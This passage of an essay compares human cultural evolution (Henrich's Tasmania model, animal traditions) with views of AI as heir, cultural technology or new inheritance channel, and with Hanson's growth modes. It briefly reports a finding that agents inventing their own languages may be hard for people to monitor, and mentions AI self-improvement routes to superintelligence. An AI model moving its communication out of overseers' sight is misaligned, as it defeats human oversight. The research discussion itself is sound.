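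Still, a factor of six is smaller than one might expect, given how differently people live now from the way they lived a few thousand years ago. One reason is that Perreault measured the sizes of artefacts, so his data don't count the replacement of the bow by the musket as a very fast change in the bow. The fastest changes are probably also missing, because a rapid change in artefacts can look just like the arrival of new people, and he had to rely on places where the same population seemed to have stayed put. Most of his artefacts come from North America, and he thinks it unclear how far the results extend to social norms or political structures. The study is good evidence that human culture changes faster than species do, but probably a poor guide to how much faster.

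A sudden change in the archaeological record doesn't need a biological cause either. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a model in which some inventions change the conditions for further invention, for instance by allowing the population to grow. Culture can then change abruptly while brains stay the same. This makes a burst of new tools weaker evidence of a sudden rise in intelligence.

### How a population can lose a skill

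If culture matters this much, groups of people with equally good brains should sometimes have very different technology. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes one way this could happen in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). He imagines a skill such as making nets, which each generation learns by copying the previous generation's best net-maker. Copying is difficult, so nearly everyone ends up worse than the person they copied. Occasionally someone does better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies that person.

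The model uses these quantities:

- *z̄* is the average skill in the population, and Δ*z̄* is its change in one generation.
- *N* is the number of people who learn from one another.
- *α* measures how hard the skill is to copy. It is the distance by which the most common result of copying falls short of the expert.
- *β* measures how much the learners' results vary.
- *ε* is Euler's constant, about 0.577. It comes from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, which Henrich uses to describe skill and copying.

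If the peak of a Gumbel distribution is at *a*, its average is *a* + *βε*, and the best of *N* people will on average be at *a* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*). The best person therefore exceeds the average by *β* ln *N*. Those who copy this person fall short by *α* − *βε* on average, because the long upper tail pulls the average result above the most common one. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill:

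Δ*z̄* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − *βε*) = −*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)

The skill holds steady when this is zero, which means that ln *N* = *α*/*β* − *ε*. The population needed to keep the skill is therefore

*N*\* = exp(*α*/*β* − *ε*)

Below this number the skill decays. Variation between learners helps to preserve it, because when everyone makes the same mistake, no one ever improves the skill by accident.

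Suppose that an easy skill has an *α*/*β* of 7 and a hard one has 9, and that a disaster cuts the number of learners from 5,000 to 1,000:

| Skill | *α*/*β* | Learners needed (*N*\*) | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7 | about 616 | +2.09*β* | +0.48*β* |
| Hard | 9 | about 4,550 | +0.09*β* | −1.52*β* |

The easy skill keeps improving, though more slowly, while the hard one starts to decay. About one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied when *α*/*β* is 7, and about one in 8,100 when it is 9. At its threshold population, each skill produces slightly more than one such learner every two generations, just enough to make up for everyone else's mistakes.

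The ratios of 7 and 9 are only illustrations. Henrich hoped that experiments with real tools would measure *α* and *β*. Without such measurements, one can explain almost any loss afterwards by choosing a suitable ratio, because raising *α*/*β* by 1 multiplies the required population by 2.7.

The long upper tail matters too. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* discusses a suggestion by the archaeologists Bentley and O'Brien that the result may depend on this choice of distribution and on learners' strong preference for the most skilled. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 learners raises the expected best by about 1.8 standard deviations with a Gumbel distribution, but by only 0.6 with an ordinary bell curve. Henrich got much the same result with a logistic distribution, but this was not a very demanding check because its upper tail falls off in the same way as the Gumbel's.

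### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People probably walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed spears. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 3,000 years later, and bone tools then disappeared.

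About 4,000 people lived on the island when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that this gave about 800 to 1,000 learners, after leaving out children and allowing for men and women learning different skills. In the illustration above, that many learners is enough for the easy skill but far too few for the hard one. Tasmanian stone tools seem to have improved slightly during the same period, which fits a model in which simple skills survive and complex ones decay.

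Others have suggested that Tasmanians gave up these tools because they had no use for them in that climate. Henrich replies that the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds, yet they had bows, nets, several kinds of barbed spear and sewn bark canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven different tools. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. This answers the climate argument fairly well, although the two regions differ in many ways besides the number of people.

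The archaeological objections are more damaging. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only artefacts we know the Tasmanians stopped making. They were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to make, whereas the model predicts that the hardest skills should be lost first.

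Vaesen and colleagues call the Tasmanians' canoes seaworthy, but Henrich describes crude rafts that women often had to pull while swimming alongside. The two sides also disagree about fishing, because the fish bones at Rocky Cape may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that it would be just as puzzling if the Tasmanians had never fished as if they had stopped. That is fair, but if they never had the skill, its absence is weaker evidence for a theory about losing skills.

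Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that people learn in the way the model requires. In small societies children learn largely from their parents, and in simulations where people copy only their parents, or only the majority, larger populations are no more skilled. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that a little copying of experts is enough. If learners copy the best person a fraction *p* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change becomes

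Δ*z̄* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(*ε* + ln *N*)]

Skill then changes more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. They cite evidence that people learn first from their parents and then from anyone more skilled, as the Aka foragers of central Africa do with great hunters. This seems to answer the objection about parents. But they left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper, so their reply doesn't address the problem of the bone points.

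Evidence from other societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one other explanation, such as environmental risk, and only two supported the model. Both concerned people who produce their own food. One of them, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), found that larger farming and herding groups had richer and more complex toolkits. Henrich and colleagues object that the negative studies used census counts, when the number that matters is how many people exchange knowledge. They are right about what the theory says, but until someone measures that number, accepting their objection means setting aside most of the evidence against the theory.

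The model probably explains how a skill can disappear better than it explains what happened in Tasmania. The argument about species uses the model only to show that equally capable people can end up with very different technology if they are connected to different numbers of other people. The model seems good enough for that, though the size of the effect is unknown.

### Traditions in other animals

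If culture sets humans apart, we also have to ask whether other animals have it. Christophe Boesch, who studied wild chimpanzees for over 30 years, thinks they do, and *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* summarizes his case. Chimpanzees in different places have their own ways of cracking nuts, extracting honey and digging for termites, and these seem to be additions to a more widely shared repertoire. Nobody watched the additions accumulate, so researchers infer their history from the differences between sites.

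Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to work out alone. Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a box that released peanuts to any animal that fetched a wooden ball, held a drawer open and put the ball inside. None of the 66 chimpanzees solved it in three months. After the researchers trained a few to demonstrate the solution, 14 others learned it. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, the first of which brought no reward. Untrained bees failed on their own even after many days with the box, but some learned both steps from a trained bee.

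These results refute the simple claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent for themselves. They don't show animals building up a series of inventions, because in both cases humans trained the demonstrators in the new skill. Accumulation may not even need special mental abilities. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* considers whether it could follow from social transmission itself.

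In response to findings like these, Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that some animal culture is cumulative, but only human culture is open-ended. An animal tradition may improve for a while and then stop, whereas people keep combining old ideas into new ones with no known limit. This fits the evidence better than the older claim that only human culture is cumulative, although nobody can observe that a process is endless, only that it hasn't ended yet. It also changes the argument about species, because many animals turn out to have a second inheritance channel of some kind, and the new feature in humans was that this channel had no obvious limit.

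### Copying or reasoning

The psychologists François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud raised a different objection in 2020. They argued that technology accumulates mainly because individuals can reason about how tools and materials work. On this view, learning from others matters, but someone who understands why a tool works can improve it even without a good teacher.

An experiment with paper planes gives them some support. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports that people who could study one earlier plane made planes that flew further over successive generations, but they did about as well as people who learned by trial and error alone. Those who could study two or four earlier planes did not improve, perhaps because there was too much to remember. This counts against the idea that having more examples to learn from is always better, and it suggests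 that individual practice accounted for most of the improvement in this task.

But one person can discover quite a lot about paper planes in an afternoon. They are much less likely to discover all 14 steps in making a Fuegian arrow, including how to straighten gnarled wood, when a small mistake at any step could ruin the result. Henrich thinks people make the obvious improvements to a tool within a few generations, leaving only those that are hard to work out. Reasoning probably produces many improvements, and culture preserves them after their inventors die.

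The ability to learn and accumulated knowledge are difficult to separate in human history because each made the other more useful. Once there was knowledge worth learning, better learners had more children and could add more knowledge. It is less clear how this began, since a large brain uses a lot of energy and there was little to learn at first. Henrich has speculated that life on the ground helped, because it freed the hands and drew people into larger groups where they could watch each other.

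Humans may differ from other species in the way this claim says even if reasoning contributed a lot to human achievements, provided its results lasted. A brilliant ape whose discoveries died with it would not have helped other apes. But if human achievements came mostly from reasoning, better minds would matter more than the cultural view suggests, and the species comparison would be somewhat more convincing.

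### A transition in evolution

If humans don't belong with ordinary new species, they may belong with the major transitions in evolution, a class that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed in 1995. These are changes in how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of the genetic code, sex and multicellular bodies. The last of their eight transitions is the move from primate societies to human societies with language. After many of the transitions, units that had reproduced on their own could do so only as part of something larger. A liver cell, for example, descends from cells that lived independently, but it depends on the body.

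Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in 2025 that humans are in the middle of such a transition, with culture overtaking genes as the main way we adapt. Culture often solves a problem before natural selection can. Glasses correct poor eyesight, and caesarean sections save mothers and babies who would once have died, so selection removes the genes involved less than it used to. These solutions depend on hospitals, schools and other institutions that no individual could maintain. Waring and Wood therefore think that people's survival increasingly depends on their society, and that societies might eventually become somewhat like organisms.

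Waring and Wood's claim that culture is overtaking genes goes further than the older theory requires. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry could include humans because language was a new way of passing on information, whatever happened to genes afterwards. By the stricter test of dependent reproduction, the human transition is far from complete, because people still have children of their own and societies don't reproduce the way bodies do. Culture can also make some genes matter more. After some populations took up dairying, genes that let adults digest milk spread through them. Perreault's figures support the view that culture is faster, but nobody has a common measure of adaptation that would show it overtaking genes. Waring and Wood may well be right about the direction of change, but whether culture is overtaking genes is still a hypothesis.

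Putting humans in this class doesn't by itself show that the changes they brought were sudden. Life existed for more than a billion years before it produced multicellular animals, and people with language lived as foragers for tens of thousands of years before any of them farmed. The list also contains only changes that proved important, so we can't use it to estimate how often a new way of passing on information transforms the world, just as we can't use a list of successful companies to estimate how often new companies succeed. Bumblebees and chimpanzees also learn from members of their own species, but this has had little effect outside their own groups.

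The evidence is good enough to reject a base rate taken from ordinary species, because humans changed the world through culture, which other species have only in a limited form. But it doesn't show that culture would have worked this way with any kind of mind. The toddlers in Herrmann's tests were already better than apes at learning from others, before they could read. If open-ended culture needed an unusual brain to start, then that brain was part of what was new, and the species comparison is incomplete rather than wrong.

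## Three ways AI could relate to human culture, and what each predicts

A language model learns from text that people wrote over many centuries, so it depends on human culture in a way that no animal species does. People disagree about what follows. AI may be an heir that has already received most of what culture had to give. It may be a new tool for passing culture between people, as printing was. Or AI systems may be starting to pass knowledge to each other, which would add a third inheritance channel to genes and culture. One system could fit more than one of these descriptions, but they lead to different forecasts of how fast AI will change the world.

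### AI as heir to culture

In most animal species, nearly everything an individual learns dies with it. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that humans rose suddenly because they found a way to reduce this loss. An animal's brain takes in billions of small lessons, but its young start again with little more than its genes. Once humans could pass on some of what they had learned, each generation could use a very large body of learning that had previously been lost.

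Pope estimates the effect in four steps:

1. A generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds.
2. A brain updates itself twice a second, which gives roughly 1.2 billion updates per generation.
3. Natural selection updates the genes of the species once in that time.
4. Only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters lasting culture. Dividing 1.2 billion by 10,000 leaves 120,000.

He concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. He thinks this estimate is conservative, because one update to a brain probably accumulates more information than one step of selection.

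The fourth step is a guess. If one part in a million survived, culture would be about 1,200 times as fast as evolution, but if only one part in a billion did, culture would have almost no advantage. So the claim that culture is faster holds for a very wide range of guesses, but the figure means little. The calculation also treats half a second of learning in one brain as equivalent to a generation of selection across a whole population, and nobody knows how to compare the two. The artefacts Perreault studied changed only about six times as fast as animal bodies over a thousand years. He measured something else, but his result suggests that most of what brains learn never shows up as lasting change.

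According to Pope, AI training has no comparable waste. Developers spend most of their computing on one large model and keep what it learns, rather than raising millions of small models, letting each one learn for a lifetime, and then deleting them all and keeping a slightly better design. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses several times as much computing as the one before. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). Recovering everything they had learned would then be equivalent to about 11 percent more computing, far less than a factor of 100,000. Researchers have also tried placing one learning process inside another, as evolution did with brains. One such method gave the inner process 10 to 40 times as much computing as the outer one, but later researchers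 got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process.

If Pope is right, human evolution is no guide to how fast AI will improve. He compares relying on it to worrying that your company's cars will explode because another company's cars, which had landmines for hubcaps, exploded. He still thinks AI could improve very fast, either because AI systems take over AI research or because they gather their own training data. For example, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists do. But he expects a less abrupt change than the one culture brought, because neither process would suddenly make learning thousands of times faster.

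A related argument is that language models should get better at using what people have written fairly steadily, because most of it was available from the start and the stock grows slowly compared with the models. Early humans, by contrast, had little culture to learn from until they had built some up. The argument seems reasonable for models that only learn from what people write. It stops applying once AI systems add a lot to the stock themselves, and even with a fixed stock, their ability to use it might improve in jumps.

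Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied to Pope in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. He points out that many animals pass on more than genes. They teach their young or let them imitate, they pass on useful microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10 percent of neurons respond both when the monkey moves its hand and when it sees another animal do the same, so monkeys seem well equipped to copy their parents. If passing on learning was so valuable and the means so common, it is odd that only humans gained so much from it.

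Kulveit thinks the important event may have been the start of culture itself, rather than an increase in how much information parents could pass to their children. Once ideas could spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, a second evolutionary search began, which led to fire, language and trade. He illustrates how sudden this could be with a fantasy world in which anyone who exactly repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises their reproductive success by 50 percent. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on 128 bits for millions of years, but nothing would have happened until someone found the right ones. He suggests that symbolic language could have been such a discovery.

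This doesn't refute Pope's account of the waste. A young monkey that copies its mother gets a head start, but if every generation passes on the same few lessons, the head start never grows. Pope's account only requires that humans were the first to pass on a growing stock of lessons. But he also wants to set evolution aside altogether, which he says depends on our understanding the mechanism behind the human jump. Kulveit seems right that we don't understand it. His conclusion is also fairly modest, because not knowing the mechanism leaves a jump in AI possible but doesn't make it likely.

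His strongest objection concerns AI. He suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then opening a new chat to see whether it has retained the explanation, as a person would. Pope counts what a model learns in training, which developers keep, but systems also work things out during use, and much of that is lost when the conversation ends. If a million copies each solve a problem that the others then have to solve again, AI wastes learning much as Pope says animals do. Nobody seems to know how much useful knowledge is lost this way. Developers can recover some of it with shared memory, or by training new models on the work of old ones. The more useful that recovered knowledge turns out to be, the weaker Pope's case becomes.

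### AI as a cultural technology

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) reject the comparison between large models and minds. They compare the models instead to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of producers and buyers know, so people can act on it without understanding the whole economy. A large model does something similar for text and pictures. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Cosma Shalizi, one of the paper's four authors, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind (writing as CRS, 2025).

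Every summary leaves things out. Developers train large models to do well on average, so the models tend to be least accurate in rare or new situations. The omissions can also shift money and power, even when the system that produces the summaries has no goals of its own. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as social technology*, Henry Farrell and Shalizi give the example of grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Grades let people trade grain without inspecting it, but grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it at a higher grade. The farmers felt cheated, and found it hard to fight a system that looked merely technical.

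This reading implies slow change with large effects. Farrell writes in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that we have been living in a "Slow Singularity" for more than two centuries. Mechanization, electricity, computers and AI are all stages of it, and each takes a long time because people have to reorganize their societies and fight over who benefits. Editors, peer review and libel law eventually tempered the effects of print, but people had to build those institutions. In this respect the forecast is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, though Farrell says more about politics and less about engineering.

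Others who study AI as part of culture expect it to move faster. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Machine culture*, divide cultural change into three processes:

- variation, or where new ideas come from
- transmission, or how people learn them
- selection, or which ones people keep

Between 1300 and 1600, Europe had a shock to each process of cultural evolution (variation, transmission and selection). Gunpowder arrived from China, Gutenberg invented his press, and renewed interest in the classical world changed what people valued. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that AI is affecting all three processes at once, since generative systems produce new designs, chatbots pass on knowledge and recommender systems influence what people see. They expect such changes to be rapid when they coincide. Their European example took three centuries, so it is better evidence that the combined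 effect can be large than that it comes quickly.

The cultural-technology view is hardest to apply to systems that make their own discoveries. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. AlphaGo calculated that a human would play its most famous move about once in 10,000 times. It was first trained on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human strategies and then found better ones. We can't describe it as a summary of what people knew about Go, because it wasn't trained on any of that knowledge.

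Even so, people learned from these programs. Brinkmann and colleagues report that the decisions of professional Go players hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then suddenly got much better. A program similar to AlphaGo Zero judged the moves, so players' scores may have risen partly because they played more like a machine. But players also began making moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had made. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes generative systems as independent sources of innovation. That description fits AlphaGo Zero better than it fits a system that recombines pictures of avocados and armchairs.

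Some new results fit the view of Farrell and colleagues. They expect large models to reveal patterns in human knowledge that no person has noticed, just as a price contains information that no single trader has. Systems that act and learn from the results are harder to reconcile with this view. Farrell and colleagues accept that such systems are possible in principle, but in early 2025 they considered them very far from human abilities. They could also say that Go programs are not large models of text and images, and Farrell and Shalizi explicitly exclude uses such as protein folding.

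That boundary has become harder to draw. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes how developers can reward a language model solely for reasoning its way to correct answers. The model still starts from human text, but it then learns partly from which of its own attempts succeed, as AlphaGo Zero did. James Evans also co-wrote the 2025 paper. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) still call AI a cultural and social technology, but they also describe it as a new actor that is rewriting culture. They think this makes culture harder to predict, because the models that researchers use to describe it now take part in it.

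How much this affects speed depends partly on whether people have to learn what machines discover. In a 2022 experiment described on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page, people copied an unintuitive but better strategy from an AI, but later learners didn't adopt it. A follow-up, *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), compared 15 all-human populations with 15 that included three machine players in the first of five generations. It treats both the difficulty of passing a discovery on and people's ability to see that it works better as important for whether it lasts. If people can't learn a strategy, they may come to rely on the machines that can use it. Human learning speed would then no longer limit the discovery's spread, and the comparison with print would be much weaker.

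### AI as a new inheritance channel

The physicist Xiao-Liang Qi takes the third view in *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026). He divides the history of information on Earth into three stages, in which the carrier is first DNA and RNA, then language, then AI. He is mainly interested in know-how. A physics student can read about an experiment in a paper, but usually has to work beside someone experienced to learn when an odd result is a mistake and when it is a discovery. If an AI system learned this kind of judgement, people could make as many copies of the system as they wanted. Qi suggests that scientists might publish an AI agent with a paper, so that readers could ask the agent why the scientists chose one method over another. He thinks AI may speed up civilization again, as language did, but gives no figures.

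AI systems can pass on what they have learned in at least three ways. A developer can copy a model's weights, the numbers in which it stores the results of its training. Several agents can read and write a shared memory. Or developers can train one model on the outputs of another. A rough comparison with human teaching looks like this:

| Method | Time needed | Fidelity | Cost of one more learner |
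|---|---|---|---|
| Human teaching | Years for a profession | Partial, since each learner rebuilds the skill | Another person's education |
| Copying weights | Often minutes | Exact | Storage, and chips to run the copy |
| Shared memory | As long as it takes to read | Exact text, but agents may use it badly | Small, but the agent must read it each time |
| Training on outputs | Hours to months | Partial | Another training run |

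A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in just under two minutes. Training a second surgeon, by contrast, takes about as long as training the first. This comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the first model may have been extremely expensive and every copy needs hardware to run on. Still, a trained model can be copied many times over far faster than a human teacher can train equally skilled students.

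Perfect copying preserves a skill but doesn't improve it. In Henrich's model of copying, a skill decays because most learners do worse than their teacher, and it improves because a few do better. Exact copying removes both effects, so improvements have to come from somewhere else, such as further training, experiments or people.

There is also no simple way to combine what two copies have learned separately. According to a comment under Kulveit's post, the usual way to transfer a model's unstated knowledge to a different model is to have it write a huge number of examples in ordinary language and train the other model on them. The comment mentions a report by Eric Drexler, who thinks AI systems could exchange knowledge much more efficiently in a format suited to their own design. If he is right, the third channel could widen quite suddenly.

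On this reading, AI could outpace human culture as culture outpaced genes, provided AI systems pass on improvements and later systems build on them. The reading is most open to objection on this condition, because so far we know much more about how well AI systems copy than about how well they accumulate improvements.

### Experiments with populations of agents

Zhuang (2025) tested this directly in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, using a population of small language models that solved mathematical problems and checked each other's solutions. Solutions that passed went into a shared memory, and the models then trained on them. The models gained an average of 8.8 to 18.9 points on mathematical tests, which brought their scores closer to those of models with at least 17 times as many parameters. Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time and found that checking by other models mattered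 most. Training on the stored solutions sustained the gains from round to round.

The small models did accumulate skill, but mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for this. Models can often check a solution more easily than they can find one, and people already knew the answers to these problems. The small models were also catching up with existing larger models, so the result doesn't show that a population can keep improving beyond the best systems of its time.

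*Language and Experience* (2025) followed an artificial learner through ten video games over ten generations, with each generation learning from a single teacher. The first generation mastered two of the games. Performance in the other eight improved over the generations, and in some it was almost perfect by the second. But in two games, later generations sometimes did worse than earlier ones. In one of these, the player had to push objects around, and a single wrong push could make the game impossible to finish, even for a player who knew the rules. Relying on one teacher made the process fragile, as one might expect from human societies in which few people know a skill.

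In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong language models invented new languages while working together, and new agents could learn some of them. Weaker models could learn languages they could not invent. The stronger agents had invented the languages themselves, unlike the demonstrators in the 2024 bumblebee and chimpanzee experiments, which had been trained. *GlossoGen* concludes that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture, which seems fair, provided that learners can also improve what they receive. It also warns that people might not be able to monitor agents that use their own language.

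Capable agents don't seem to be enough for cultural growth. *TerraLingua* (2026) placed agents in a simulated world and found that they built on each other's creations when environmental pressure, limited cognitive abilities and shared artefacts reinforced one another. Under other conditions, their societies collapsed or stopped developing. If this holds more widely, we can't predict cultural growth among AI systems from their intelligence alone, much as we can't predict a people's technology from their brains.

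Results also vary between models. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game about giving to others. After each of ten generations, the more successful half survived and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents, fell among GPT-4o agents, and did not rise reliably among Gemini 1.5 agents. But a model may tend to write more generous strategies each time it is asked for a new one, which would look like learning from the survivors. The 2026 study therefore adds a condition without selection to its own experiment. Researchers should probably run a control like this before claiming that agents have built a culture.

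The AI agents on Moltbook, a social network built for them, run on models trained on text about thousands of human governments and religions, so they had no need to invent either. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports that 27,269 of these agents developed the same social institutions as human societies in three to five days instead of millennia. Their posts mentioned governance 99,952 times and the economy 99,379 times, and they had a religion called Crustafarianism with five tenets and 51 subscribers. The study's subtitle refers to an "illusion of sociality". Its counts show what the agents talked about better than what they built, and an agent can describe in a few seconds an institution that people took centuries to develop.

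### The case for a social intelligence explosion

Evans and colleagues think the third channel will change how intelligence grows. They consider the common picture of an intelligence explosion, in which a single machine improves itself until it is far beyond everyone else, "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of groups. Primate intelligence increased with the size of social groups, language let people build on what others knew, and writing and law let institutions outlast their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy.

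Evans and colleagues see the same pattern inside current AI systems. An earlier study by some of them found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. When the researchers encouraged this, the models became more accurate on hard problems. Agents can also copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and combine the results. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and eventually trillions of agents to work together in this way, with intelligence growing more like a city than a single mind.

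If the argument in the last section is right, history supports part of this view, because humans became powerful through groups that accumulated knowledge. But the debates inside reasoning models are also evidence against it, because one model can apparently hold a whole debate by itself. A company could run a million copies of that model with shared memory and common instructions, and outsiders might struggle to tell whether they faced a society or a single very capable system. Social processes also don't have to be slow. Human institutions change slowly partly because people take years to train and can speak to only a few others at a time, and neither limit applies to AI agents.

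Copies of the same AI model tend to make the same mistakes. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) argues that groups drive innovation when their members think differently and have institutions that help them work together. Copying one model exactly is the cheapest way to add AI workers, but it adds no new points of view. So the features that make the third channel fast may also make it less inventive, unless developers keep their agents diverse.

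It is too early to say that the social route will be the main one. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) lists four routes to superintelligence: scaling up existing systems, finding new kinds of AI, having AI improve itself, and forming large collectives of agents. Keeping the single self-improving machine as a possibility, as the paper does, seems wiser than using evidence from primates and Sumerian scribes to rule it out.

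### Observations that would favour each reading

One could test the first reading by running two groups of the same model for a year. Agents in one group would keep and share what they learned at work, while every agent in the other would start fresh each time. If the first group ended up only slightly better, that would suggest, as Pope thinks, that AI already inherits human culture and has little wasted learning left to recover. A gap that kept widening would count against his view, though a small initial gain would not.

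The cultural-technology view would gain support if AI systems remained much better at problems people had already written about than at new ones, even after developers had trained them to act and search. It would also gain support if AI discoveries mattered mainly after people had understood and adopted them. If the view is right, AI progress should slow where human records are thin or institutions are slow to change. Repeated discoveries in many fields by systems that gathered their own evidence would count against it, especially if other machines used the discoveries before people understood them.

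The best evidence for the third reading would be several generations of agents that kept improving without new human data and without people choosing which improvements to keep. The agents would have to work on unsolved problems, with a reliable outside check on the results. Otherwise, they might only be recovering knowledge from their training or getting better at producing work that other agents rate highly. If the improvement soon levelled off, as animal traditions seem to, AI systems would have a new way of copying knowledge but not yet an open-ended culture.

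## Farming, industry and electricity as comparisons

Farming and industry changed how fast the human economy grew, though economists have only rough estimates of how much. Researchers have drawn two opposite lessons about AI from economic history. Hanson looks at two million years of output, finds a few enormous accelerations, and thinks another may be coming. Narayanan and Kapoor look at electricity, which took decades to change almost everything.

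Both could be right about the past. Electricity doesn't appear as a separate acceleration in Hanson's history because it arrived when industry was already speeding up growth. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI is one more technology within the industrial economy or the start of an economy that grows in a new way.

### Three growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson describes human history as a succession of three growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. His data are 54 estimates of world product, the total value of everything people produce, going back to 2 million BC.

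Because there are no records of world product in 2 million BC, the economic historian Brad De Long calculated it from population estimates. For most of history people lived close to subsistence, so twice as many people meant about twice as much output. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson replaced De Long's figures with ones based partly on genetic evidence, which suggests there were about ten thousand people two million years ago.

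Hanson then needed a rule for combining an old mode with a new one that grows up inside it. He used a standard formula from economics:

*C* = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

Here *x* is the output of the old mode, *y* is the output of the new one, and *a* controls how abrupt the transition between them is. If *a* is 1, the two outputs add up. If *a* is large, total output is close to whichever is larger, so growth changes sharply when the new mode overtakes the old. A value just above zero makes the change very gradual. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for industry. The difference makes some sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, whereas better farming released workers for factories and factories made better farm tools.

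| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 | about 140 times |

The last row looks odd, since the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth century and the world economy has never doubled in six years. Hanson's explanation is that the change to industry is so gradual that we are still in the middle of it. World product was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which describes it as slowly approaching a doubling time of six years.

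If the next mode speeds up growth by the same factor as the move from foraging to farming did, its doubling time will be industry's 6.3 years divided by about 250, or 1.3 weeks. Using the factor for the move from farming to industry gives 2.3 weeks. In an illustration where the new mode first affects growth in 2041, the economy grows more in the following six years than in the previous two million.

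Hanson is less confident about when this might happen. If each mode lasts until the economy has grown by about the same factor as in earlier modes, something faster should have replaced industry in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 or 2075. He suggests that modes might change because a faster way of growing may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size or density, or until some technology becomes cheap enough. The faster way then starts small, and most people don't notice it until it makes up a good part of the economy. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product still took around a century to double.

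For AI, this suggests watching for a part of the economy that doubles much faster than the rest and keeps doing so as it gets bigger. The second condition matters more because, as Hanson points out, many things grow faster than the economy for a while, but nearly all slow down when the rest of the economy can't keep up.

He expects a new mode to speed up the whole economy, and he doubts that one AI project would race ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky feared. World product can't be used to settle that argument, because it adds everyone's output together and would rise just as fast if a single company produced most of the new output.

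### How far two transitions can take us

A doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is a narrow range for such a strange forecast. It is based on two transitions, from which we can learn very little about how much a third might differ. Hanson adds a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains before humans as an earlier growth mode. The largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, which gives a forecast of 2.1 weeks. But brain size and world product are different quantities, as he acknowledges, so this agreement adds little support for the forecast.

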